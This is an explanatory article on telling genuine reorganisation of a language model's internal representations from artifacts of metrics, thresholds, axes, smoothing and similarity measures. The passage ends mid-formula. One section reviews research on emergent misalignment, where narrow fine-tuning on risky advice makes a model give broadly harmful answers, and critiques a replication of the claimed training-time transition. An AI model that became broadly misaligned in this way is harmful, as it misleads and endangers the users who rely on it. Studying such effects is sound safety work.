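# Telling real internal reorganisation from analysis artifacts in interpretability studies

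## What it means for a model's representations to reorganise

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Some findings describe a network at a single point, such as what kind of information a certain layer holds. Others describe how a network changes during training or over a long prompt. These studies report a shift in the network's internal organisation, often within a short interval, and often call it a "phase transition", a term from physics. Such a shift might explain a sudden change in what a model can do, or be an early sign of one. It is also easy to misidentify, because several of the choices an analyst makes in producing a graph can make a slow change, or no change, look like a sharp transition, or can hide a real one.

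### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then computes new lists from the old ones. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat such a list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, so they can describe distances and directions.

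Nearly all current language models are transformers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on how these networks work internally, describes the architecture as a token embedding (the list of numbers that initially represents a token) followed by a series of layers. Each layer takes its input from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its result back to that channel. The stream after layer 26 is therefore the embedding plus everything the first 26 layers added, and neighbouring layers hold similar activations.

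Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers used in this arithmetic, in many thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. Researchers can run the same text through successive checkpoints to see how the activations change. They can learn little from a single activation, so they usually study the representation, which is the pattern of activations for a set of inputs. This pattern includes the distances and directions among the activations, such as whether Monday lies near Tuesday. A representational transition is a claimed change in that pattern, concentrated in a short interval of training.

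Such intervals run along four axes.

- Training step. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, followed the small open model Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints and found a jump between steps 256 and 512.
- Fine-tuning step, in a shorter round of further training on special data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, re-examined a 2025 claim by Turner and colleagues that a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples passes through a sharp transition into broad misbehaviour.
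- Context length, the amount of prompt so far. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, reported a "sudden re-organization" of word representations as a prompt grew.
- Depth. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that the number of dimensions the activations really occupy peaks in the middle layers, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) treats such a peak as the mark of a phase in which the network builds abstract linguistic features.

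Training and fine-tuning change a model's weights, but lengthening the prompt or moving to a later layer does not. A transition across prompt lengths or layers is therefore a change in how one fixed network handles its input.

### From activations to a curve

The analysis pipeline is the set of steps from raw activations to a reported result, and the experiment by Park and colleagues includes all of them. They placed 16 unrelated words (apple, sand, math and so on) on an invisible four-by-four grid and generated random walks over it, so that each word in a prompt is a grid neighbour of the word before. They then ran these prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded activations from the residual stream. A prompt of 1,400 tokens yields about 184 million numbers over the 32 layers, and the rest of the pipeline discards nearly all of them.

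For their main picture they kept one layer, the 26th. For each word they averaged its activations over the latest 50 tokens, which left 16 vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA), a method that projects data onto the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, turned these into 16 dots on a page. To get a number as well as a picture they computed the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

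where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when grid neighbours lie close together. Computing it at many context lengths gives the curve.

Each of these steps could have been done differently. On a random walk, a 50-token window contains a corner word about twice and a central word about four times, so some of the 16 averages rest on about two observations. A later re-analysis, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts), averaged over the last 200 positions. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divided the energy by the total squared distance among all the words, so that shrinking the whole cloud of points would not by itself lower the score.

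Studies of training face a different set of decisions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, fed web text to successive checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and kept only the last token of each sequence at the last layer. They then computed an effective dimension, an estimate of how many directions carry the representation's variance. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, their version is

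$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which equals $k$ when the variance spreads evenly over $k$ directions. It fell early in training, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again, while the training loss (the prediction error that training reduces) declined almost without interruption. Song and colleagues kept many tokens per document, but they discarded the first few and any with outsized activations, left out the embedding and the final block, and worked on logarithmic axes. They had reasons for all of this. It still means that the two groups' curves for Pythia are curves of different things.

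### Four claims in one sentence

"The representations reorganised around step 500" can mean that their numerical values changed, that their geometry changed, that the change was abrupt, or that it affected what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim a study can make about reorganisation is that the activations changed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for transitions in Pythia-1B by tracking accuracy on grammar tests together with the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations across checkpoints. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The paper uses this method to pick checkpoints for closer study, which is reasonable. But a drop in cosine similarity shows only that the activations moved, and they can all move together without changing how they relate to one another.

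Rotating the points (1,0) and (0,1) by 90 degrees about the origin moves them to (0,1) and (−1,0). Each vector now has cosine 0 with its earlier self, so a point-by-point comparison shows no similarity. Yet the distance between the two points is still $\sqrt2$, and the angle between them is still a right angle. A later layer can compute from the new pair anything it could compute from the old one, provided its weights undo the rotation. To show that the geometry changed, a researcher has to show a change in a quantity that rotation preserves. Song and colleagues chose their two coordinates for this reason. One is the distance of a document's average activation from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document; the other is the effective dimension of that spread. Neither changes under rotation or uniform rescaling.

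Whether a change is abrupt is a separate question, and the answer depends on which quantity is measured and over which stretch of training. In the Pythia-1.4B run, the share of deep-layer states that fall in the region typical of trained models rose from almost zero to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512. In the same interval, the extent to which one layer's displacement carries over into the next dropped sharply. A third quantity, the rate at which the paths of different documents converge as they pass through the layers, turned positive without a jump. However, Song and colleagues fitted that rate on pooled checkpoints, which would blur any jump. The interval is also short only when counted in steps, since the total amount of training doubled over it.

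Readers tend to take away the claim about behaviour, which the geometry supports least directly. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the relationship between the two exactly for a network of two linear layers, whose output for input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$ and whose hidden activation is $W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output identical because the $Q$s cancel. But it changes the hidden activations, and unless $Q$ merely rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them, it also changes their geometry. Braun and colleagues took a random walk through the perfect solutions to a task, and the hidden layer changed continuously while the output stayed the same. In one solution the hidden points form the shape of an elephant. The same representations can also support different functions. However,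 the paper also shows that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have to use representations that reflect the task. How close a large language model comes to tolerating such noise is an empirical question.

Measurements on real models give some reason for caution. Li and colleagues removed from OLMo-2-7B the ten directions along which its activations vary most, the ones a PCA plot would show first, and accuracy on a test of science questions went from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 15.5%. Rao and colleagues looked for the reported fine-tuning transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while alternating its training data between harmful and sound financial advice. They saw the signature, a sudden turn in the path of the fine-tuned weights, at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and across training it did not consistently track misbehaviour.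 Because this signature is in the weights, it is only indirect evidence about representations. In their behavioural results, the model at first seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and then to resist further corruption, but once they had matched the good answers to the bad ones in length, they could corrupt it again.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) first finds the layers where activations change most, then tests whether the change has anything to do with abstraction. It presents the same rules in two vocabularies that share no words and compares the resulting representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. Alignment between the vocabularies rises in roughly the same middle layers where activations change most. This supports a claim about what the representations encode,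 which the size of the change alone could not support, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on that content.

### Artifact, by-product or functional reorganisation

A reported transition, once tested, can turn out to be one of three things. It is an artifact if the analysis pipeline produced it and the network did not change in the way described. It is a by-product if the change is real but the behaviour attributed to it does not depend on it. It is a functional reorganisation if the change is real and the behaviour does depend on it.

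Researchers can expose an artifact by varying the analysis pipeline, or by applying it to a null model, a system or dataset built to lack the claimed structure. Measurement alone, however careful, can't tell a functional reorganisation from a by-product. For that, researchers have to intervene in the network, for example by ablating a component (switching it off) to see what depends on it.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable for a given context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context, and inert if it does not, even when an outside observer can decode it. The same pattern may therefore be deployable in one task and inert in another. The word grid is a disputed case. The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis reproduces the geometry and calls it a "byproduct of how the model solves the task". It also uses the word "artifact", but "by-product" is the right word because,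 on its own account, the mixing behind the pattern takes place inside the network. A by-product that reliably accompanies a change in behaviour can still serve as a marker of that change.

### Four ways for the inference to fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the day indicated that parts of its brain responded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, recommends running interpretability methods on randomised networks as a comparable check and sorts the field's errors into four kinds.

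Estimation error is the familiar kind of artifact. It occurs when the result varies with the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), the dataset or the settings, or when the analyst has looked in many places without correcting for it. Someone who scans 32 layers at 19 checkpoints and reports the largest jump may find it elsewhere with a fresh sample of prompts. *Tracing the complexity profiles* guards against part of this by computing its depth curve on five separate sets of 10,000 sequences.

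When an analysis is misspecified, even the best explanation it allows fits the data badly. If an analyst fits a single step to a quantity that falls, rises and falls again, as Li and colleagues found for effective dimension, the software will still return a best-fitting step.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Explanations that differ only by an agreed symmetry, such as a rotation, can count as one. For example, at step 0, before any training, the deep layers of Pythia-1.4B already lie in the region of Song and colleagues' map typical of trained models, so position on the map cannot distinguish an untrained network from a fully trained one.

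The remaining error is measuring one thing and making a claim about another. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of reporting that a network computes a concept because a linear classifier can decode it from the activations. Among transition studies, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a "concentrated restructuring of internal representations" at around steps 230 to 250, but the evidence it summarises for this is word lengths, word counts and similar statistics of the generated text. The text may well have changed abruptly in all five training runs, but those statistics cannot establish whether the representations did.

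Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and comparison with suitable null models deals with much of the mismatch, but more data does not resolve non-identifiability. For example, a thousand extra documents at step 0 would have placed the untrained Pythia in the same region, with smaller error bars. Song and colleagues could tell it from a trained network only because they also measured how its activations move from one layer to the next.

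## How scales and thresholds can make gradual change look sudden

Researchers debated whether sudden changes in language models' abilities were real before they asked the same about changes in the models' internal representations. The earlier debate was about "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models score at chance and large ones score well, with little in between. Wei and colleagues listed 137 of them in 2022. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers score the answers could produce such jumps.

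### Scores without partial credit

Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens in ten | Exact match on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

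From the first row to the last, per-token accuracy rises by 18 points and exact match by 71 points, while the number of wrong tokens falls linearly as $p$ rises. The effect is sharper for longer answers. At 50 tokens, the same improvement in per-token accuracy raises exact match from about one in 70,000 to 0.36.

Schaeffer and colleagues derived the rise in $p$ from the usual scaling laws, in which the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. They conceded that real errors are not independent, but the predicted curves resembled the published ones. They then scored the arithmetic answers of four GPT-3 models in two ways. Under exact match, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits, but under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that need correcting, the same answers improved smoothly with model size.

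Small test sets also make gradual change look more sudden. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every model in the family scored above chance. They also found that two of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One is exact match, and the other gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise.

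*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. Let $Z_s$ be a continuous score for a model of scale $s$, and $\tau$ the pass mark. The benchmark reports

$$A_s=\mathbb{P}\{Z_s>\tau\}.$$

If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the pass rate climbs from 10% to 90% while the average moves by only $2.56\,\sigma$. The climb therefore looks steeper when the test items are about equally hard, because their scores cross the pass mark at about the same time.

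Thresholds can also make gradual change in representations look sudden. In Song and colleagues' study of Pythia-1.4B, the steepest curve was the share of deep-layer states inside the region typical of trained models. This share is a pass rate, since each state counts as either inside or outside the region's boundary. A cloud of states drifting steadily across that boundary would produce the same steep rise. The carry-over of displacement from layer to layer, which dropped in the same interval, is stronger evidence of an abrupt change because it doesn't depend on a boundary.

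### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that smooth metrics can also mislead. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but only one edit away, so edit distance may reward changes that don't reflect better arithmetic. They also point out that one of the smooth-looking plots has a logarithmic vertical axis, which compresses a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% into a small space.

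Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off Schaeffer and colleagues used when searching BIG-Bench for jumps. The search divided the total change in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes (strictly, the root of the median squared change), and they say the result had to be above 100. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90% get 8.5, while a perfectly straight rise over four models gets 3. The jump to 90% does raise the result, but not enough to pass the cut-off.

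Some transitions persist when researchers replace the metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted benchmark scores against training loss. On four of twelve benchmarks, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For two of the four, both sets of exam questions, they repeated the analysis using the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The threshold remained with both metrics, as a flat stretch followed by what Du and colleagues themselves describe as a gradual climb. This is good evidence that an ability can begin to improve at a particular loss, but weaker evidence that it improves suddenly.

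*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses a stricter continuous score, the largest loss on any single token of the correct answer. As in exact match, one badly predicted token is enough to make the result poor, but this score has no threshold. Small models trained on addition from different seeds still fell into separate clusters. A curve through one run per model size can therefore look sharp or smooth depending on which cluster each run falls in. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Gu and colleagues that found sharp transitions in validation loss, the prediction error on held-out text, as model size or the mix of training data varies.

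According to a secondhand summary, Sun and Wang fitted curves to the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. The study's design makes that result more likely, because the fitting method produces smooth curves. Also, if different model families jump at different sizes, pooling them turns the jumps into a gradual slope.

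*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden change but not others, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in internal mechanism. One reason is that a model's overall performance can change abruptly while its components change gradually, or the reverse. Induction heads, for example, are components that continue a repeated sequence: after "A B … A" they predict "B". In controlled experiments the paper cites, many heads acquire this behaviour gradually, and only their combined effect changes sharply. Conversely, if a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, its total loss can fall smoothly. So neither a benchmark jump nor a smooth loss curve is good evidence of whether any component changed abruptly.

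*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* addresses the objection that the choice of metric can make gradual change look sudden. It shows that its text statistics are continuous and change abruptly at the same time, so the jump doesn't come from applying a pass mark. But the statistics all describe the same text, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. If a model begins to write longer words, its vocabulary and word distribution change as well.

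### Axes, checkpoints and smoothing

Even a well-chosen measure needs a horizontal axis. Studies of training often use a logarithmic one, because so much happens early on. Take a quantity that closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its final value at every step:

$$y(t)=1-e^{-t/T}.$$

Against ordinary steps it rises fastest at the very start and then flattens, and nobody would call it a transition. Against the logarithm of $t$ its slope is

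$$\frac{dy}{d\ln t}=\frac{t}{T}\,e^{-t/T},$$

which peaks at $t=T$. The same data now form an S, with a flat start, a steep middle and an apparent transition at step $T$. The rise from 10% to 90% runs from $0.105\,T$ to $2.30\,T$, a factor of 22, and on an axis from step 1 to step 100,000 it fills about a quarter of the width.

A linear axis can make a gradual change early in training look sudden. A change spread evenly between steps 256 and 512, a doubling, takes up about a quarter of one percent of a 100,000-step plot and looks almost vertical. In the models that Barez and colleagues describe, induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, also a doubling. Readers can judge such an interval only if researchers report its width both as a number of steps and as a ratio, and show the curve on both linear and logarithmic axes.

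The spacing of checkpoints limits what either plot can show. If a researcher has checkpoints only from steps 256 and 512, a jump at step 300 and a steady climb between the two give the same two points. The interval is an upper bound on how long the change took, and a line drawn between the points adds no information. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, so a change much faster than that would appear in their plots as a single step between neighbouring checkpoints. A dip that recovered between two checkpoints would not appear at all. Researchers can address this by restarting training from the earlier checkpoint, with the same data order, and saving more often.

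Smoothing moves transitions as well as blurring them. A common method replaces each value with a running average,

$$s_t=\beta s_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,y_t.$$

With $\beta=0.99$, the smoothed curve reaches half the height of a clean jump about 69 steps after the jump occurs. If a researcher smooths the behavioural curve but not the internal one, an internal change that happened at the same time as the behavioural change will seem to come first and to predict it. Du and colleagues suspect this kind of distortion in published curves for LLaMA-65B, which depart from the general trend only in the first tenth of training.

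### Counting transitions with a threshold

Some studies identify sudden changes with a numerical rule instead of judging them by eye. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) fine-tuned three image-recognition networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Every five epochs, he measured class separability at four places in each network. Class separability is the share of the scatter among activations that lies between image classes rather than within them. He counted a "phase transition" whenever any of the four values had changed by more than 5% of its starting level since the previous measurement.

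This rule can count transitions even when the change is perfectly steady. If separability rises evenly from 0.20 to 0.32 over ten intervals, each change is 0.012, or 6% of the starting value, and the rule counts ten transitions. If it rises evenly to only 0.29, each change is 4.5% and the rule counts none. The rule also counts none for the first rise if separability is measured every epoch instead of every five epochs, because each change is then only 1.2%.

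In the published counts for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the 18-layer network averaged 0.7 transitions and the 101-layer network averaged 8.7. Measuring every five epochs gives only nine or ten chances to register a transition, so the deepest network registered one at nearly every chance. That pattern is more naturally described as continuous drift than as repeated reorganisation.

Jithendrakumar reports that runs with more transitions ended with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.84 on CIFAR-10. But depth is correlated with both, and when he controlled for the three architectures as separate categories, the correlation was +0.04. He acknowledges that he tried only one threshold and did not keep the raw curves needed to try others. He partly defends his finding by noting that a rank-based correlation gives similar results. That would address the concern about the threshold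 if changing it kept the runs in the same order, but changing it can reorder them, as in the example of the two straight lines.

### Testing a step against a smooth curve

A step function can fit gradual change well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a change was abrupt. The best single step through a straight line explains 75% of its variance, because each half of the line has half the range and so a quarter of the variance. Researchers who claim that a change was abrupt have to show that a step, or something close to one, fits better than a gradual alternative.

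One way is to make the width of the change something the data can estimate. In the logistic curve

$$y(t)=a+\frac{b}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)/w}},$$

The midpoint is $t_0$, and $w$ sets the width. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about $4.4\,w$, and the curve approaches a step as $w$ goes to zero. The range of uncertainty in $w$ matters more than the estimate itself. If that range runs from the gap between checkpoints to the length of the whole run, the data fit both a sudden jump and a gradual change.

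Analysts usually choose where to place a step after seeing the curve, and the largest of many candidate steps will look impressive even in noise. To account for this, the analyst can fit a smooth curve to the data, generate a thousand artificial curves from it with realistic noise at the same checkpoints, and search each for its best step. If many of them contain a step as good as the one in the real data, the data do not support a transition. The simulated noise needs to be correlated across checkpoints in the same way as the real errors, or the test will detect false transitions too often.

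Physicists have a related method for detecting transitions without knowing in advance which quantity will jump. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, applied it to the text that models produce. For each candidate point, they pool the outputs from $L$ settings on its left and $L$ on its right and ask how well an ideal classifier could tell the two pools apart. The score is 0 if the pools are indistinguishable and 1 if perfectly distinguishable. It stays level under steady drift and peaks at a transition.

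One experiment used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different integers for T. The score peaked clearly around 42 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, but stayed flat for models without such training. The choice of $L$ sets the scale on which a change counts as sudden, so a peak that appears at only one value of $L$ is suspect. The method also assumes evenly spaced settings, so the growing gaps between training checkpoints at steps 256, 512 and 1,000 can raise the score.

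A genuine peak may still have a mundane cause. When Arnold and colleagues prompted the Pythia models with only a number, the output changed sharply between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia encodes 2020 as one token and 2021 as two.

### The claimed transition in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year, Turner and colleagues built smaller versions of the effect and reported that it appears through a sharp transition. As Rao and colleagues describe the claim, the gradient norm (the size of the correction that training calls for) spikes, the path of the trained weights turns suddenly, and misaligned behaviour sets in. *Emergent Misalignment*, a set of conference workshop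 slides by Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), already lists "Phase transitions exist during training" under what researchers know.

Arnold and Lörch also studied emergent misalignment in 2025 and looked for its order parameters. In physics, an order parameter is a single quantity that shows which phase a system is in. Density, for example, distinguishes water from steam. An order parameter would let researchers say what changes at the transition as well as when it occurs, provided it does not itself depend on a threshold.

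Turner and colleagues could follow a path through the weights because they trained very few of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it, $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. As *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) sets out, $B$ normally starts at zero and $A$ at random values. In a rank-1 adapter $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so that, apart from a fixed scaling factor, the layer computes

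$$W_0x+b\,(a\cdot x).$$

It measures the input along $a$ and adds a corresponding amount of $b$ to the output, so the vectors $a$ and $b$ contain everything the model learns in fine-tuning.

### The local cosine

To detect a turn, both groups used a local cosine. Let $v_t$ be one of these lists at step $t$. The researcher takes the displacement from step $t$ back to step $t-k$ and the displacement from step $t$ forward to step $t+k$, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

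$$c_k(t)=\frac{(v_{t-k}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+k}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-k}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+k}-v_t\rVert}.$$

Four simple cases give the scale its meaning.

- On a straight path the two displacements point in opposite directions, and the cosine is −1.
- On a random walk they are sums of separate, unrelated steps. In a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost perpendicular, and the cosine is close to 0.
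- For independent noise around a fixed point $m$, write $v_t=m+e_t$, where $e_t$ has average squared length $S$. Both displacements contain the same $-e_t$, so their dot product averages $S$, while each has average squared length $2S$. The cosine is about +1/2.
- If the path reverses and returns the way it came, both displacements point the same way, and the cosine is +1.

The third case causes trouble. Suppose the weights move in a straight line with velocity $u$ and jitter around it with the same noise. Then

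$$c_k\approx\frac{S-k^2\lVert u\rVert^2}{2S+k^2\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

When the drift over $k$ steps is three times the size of the noise, the cosine is −0.73. When the path has slowed until the drift is a third of the noise, the cosine is +0.42. On a graph, this large rise looks like a turn, though the path has not changed direction. The noise in real training is not fully independent, because much of the jitter in the weights persists from step to step. If the noise has correlation $\rho$ over $k$ steps, the cosine's ceiling falls from 1/2 to $(1-\rho)/2$, which makes the false turn smaller but does not remove it.

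Changing $k$ distinguishes a corner from a slowdown. A right-angled corner gives a cosine of 0 at every $k$, as long as the path is straight on either side. A rise caused by slowing shrinks as $k$ grows, because drift accumulates and noise does not. In the example, doubling $k$ reduces it from +0.42 to +0.23. Plotting displacement lengths beside the cosine would also reveal a slowdown.

Following $b$ alone is also a problem because the adapter's effect depends only on the product $BA$, which stays the same if $b$ doubles and $a$ halves. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by tracking the directions of the product and measuring how much they overlap between two steps. For a rank-1 adapter, this means comparing the lines along which $b$ and $a$ point, whatever their length. Once the adapter has grown, a path that merely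 slows keeps its overlap near 1. Close to the start, where $b$ is nearly zero, a little noise can change its direction a lot.

### The attempted replication

Rao and colleagues tested the claim on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with 6,000 questions about money. Each question had a risky answer from Turner and colleagues' dataset and a sound one that Rao and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. They trained the model on risky answers, then sound ones, then risky ones again, and also in the opposite order. They used a single rank-1 adapter in some runs and larger rank-32 adapters throughout the model in others.

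To measure behaviour, the researchers put eight harmless questions to the model, sampled 50 answers to each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They took both cut-offs from Turner and colleagues, so both studies report the share of answers that meet them. Even if fine-tuning lowered the average alignment grade at a constant pace, the share below 30 could still rise along a steep S-shaped curve. The coherence cut-off can also raise the misalignment rate if answers become more coherent but no more harmful. Plotting the average grades would show whether the steepness comes from the model or from the cut-offs, without any new training.

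The model appeared to resist renewed corruption because the sound answers in the original dataset were considerably longer than the risky ones. The resistance vanished once Rao and colleagues matched the answers in length. Length also affects the horizontal axis, since a training step on long answers contains more tokens than a step on short ones.

The study measured the internal signature using the local cosine with $k=5$ and excluded points with very short displacements. This filter removes some of the stretches where noise dominates, but it adds another fixed cut-off, and the study reports no other value of $k$. In the later phases, the spike near step 200 did not recur, and the cosine rose and fell in waves regardless of the training data.

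Their conclusion that the spike does not reliably track misalignment goes further than the evidence. They compare the spike from the run with a single adapter against misalignment scores from the run with adapters throughout the model. The comparison needs the behavioural scores from the single-adapter run, which they had. The gradient norm in the all-adapter run also spiked at about step 200, and they call this spike "spurious" without testing whether it is. If the two runs shared a data order, an unusual batch of examples could have disturbed both at the same step. A rerun with the data shuffled would settle whether it did.

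The missing spike in the third phase is also ambiguous. On the original data, the model did not become misaligned again in that phase. If the cosine curves come from those runs, a marker of the onset of misalignment should not appear there, so its absence slightly supports Turner and colleagues.

The timing of the behavioural change is also uncertain. Rao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every fifth step and graded every 25th checkpoint. Taken literally, that puts the behavioural scores 125 steps apart, too far to tell whether behaviour changed at step 200 or well before or after it. They report one score at step 5 of a phase, so the spacing was probably finer in places. They used one base model, ran the cosine analysis on one dataset, and report no repeat runs with different seeds. They mention similar behavioural trends for bad medical advice but give no figures.

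The study shows that the behavioural effect is sensitive to answer length and that a spike in the local cosine is not a reliable warning sign. It does not show that the original transition was an artifact. Showing that would require measuring the cosine, the displacement lengths and the average grades in the same runs, with several values of $k$ and several seeds.

Even a confirmed turn in $b$ would show a change in the adapter's weights, not in activations, although Rao and colleagues call what they measure "representational drift". The turn changes the direction that the adapter adds to a layer's output, but its effect on the representation depends on how large a component real inputs have along $a$ and on how later layers process the difference.

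## How the choice of similarity and dimension measure affects the result

When a researcher compares the activations of two checkpoints, the result depends heavily on the similarity measure. One measure can give a score near 0 and another a score near 1 for the same pair, because they are sensitive to different kinds of change.

### What each similarity measure ignores

The activations from one checkpoint on $n$ inputs form a table $X$ with one row per input and $d$ columns, and $Y$ is the matching table from the other checkpoint. For most measures, the analyst first centres both tables by subtracting each column's average.

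The simplest measure is the average cosine between each row of $X$ and the same row of $Y$. It ignores only the length of the vectors, so rotating all the points together lowers it. A component that all activations share can inflate it. If that component is three times as long as the part that varies between inputs, even the activations for two unrelated inputs have a cosine of about 0.9.

Procrustes distance allows for rotation. It is

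$$\min_Q\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F,$$

where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A standard decomposition of $X^\top Y$ gives the best $Q$ directly. Any remaining distance reflects a difference in shape or size, and analysts who don't want size to count rescale both tables first.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, the analyst computes the distance between every pair of inputs within $X$, does the same within $Y$, and correlates the ranks of the two lists. Changing the distances, even by a lot, therefore doesn't affect the result as long as their order stays the same.

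Linear CKA compares inner products instead of ranks. For centred tables,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but it changes when a representation is stretched more in some directions than in others. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores that stretching too, because applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change its result. CCA is therefore useless when there are no more inputs than dimensions, since it then generally returns 1 for any two representations.

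Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the share of each input's $k$ closest neighbours that are the same in $X$ and $Y$. It depends only on which points are close to each other.

### Similarity by chance

Two unrelated representations do not have a CKA of zero. Suppose every entry of $X$ and $Y$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with variance 1. The numerator then averages $nd^2$, and each factor in the denominator is about $\sqrt{nd(n+d+1)}$, so

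$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d+1}.$$

Two models whose representations have nothing in common can still get a high score on linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) if they are compared on too few inputs. For activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the score expected by chance is 0.98 with 100 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of activations and $n$ the number of inputs, and that it also inflates the score when the two representations do share a signal. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours, so it does not depend on $d$. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs it is 0.01.

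The inflation comes from comparing each input with itself. Let $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ be the tables of inner products between inputs. The numerator of CKA is the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs, including the pairs where $i=j$. Those diagonal terms are products of squared lengths, so they are positive even if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and computes

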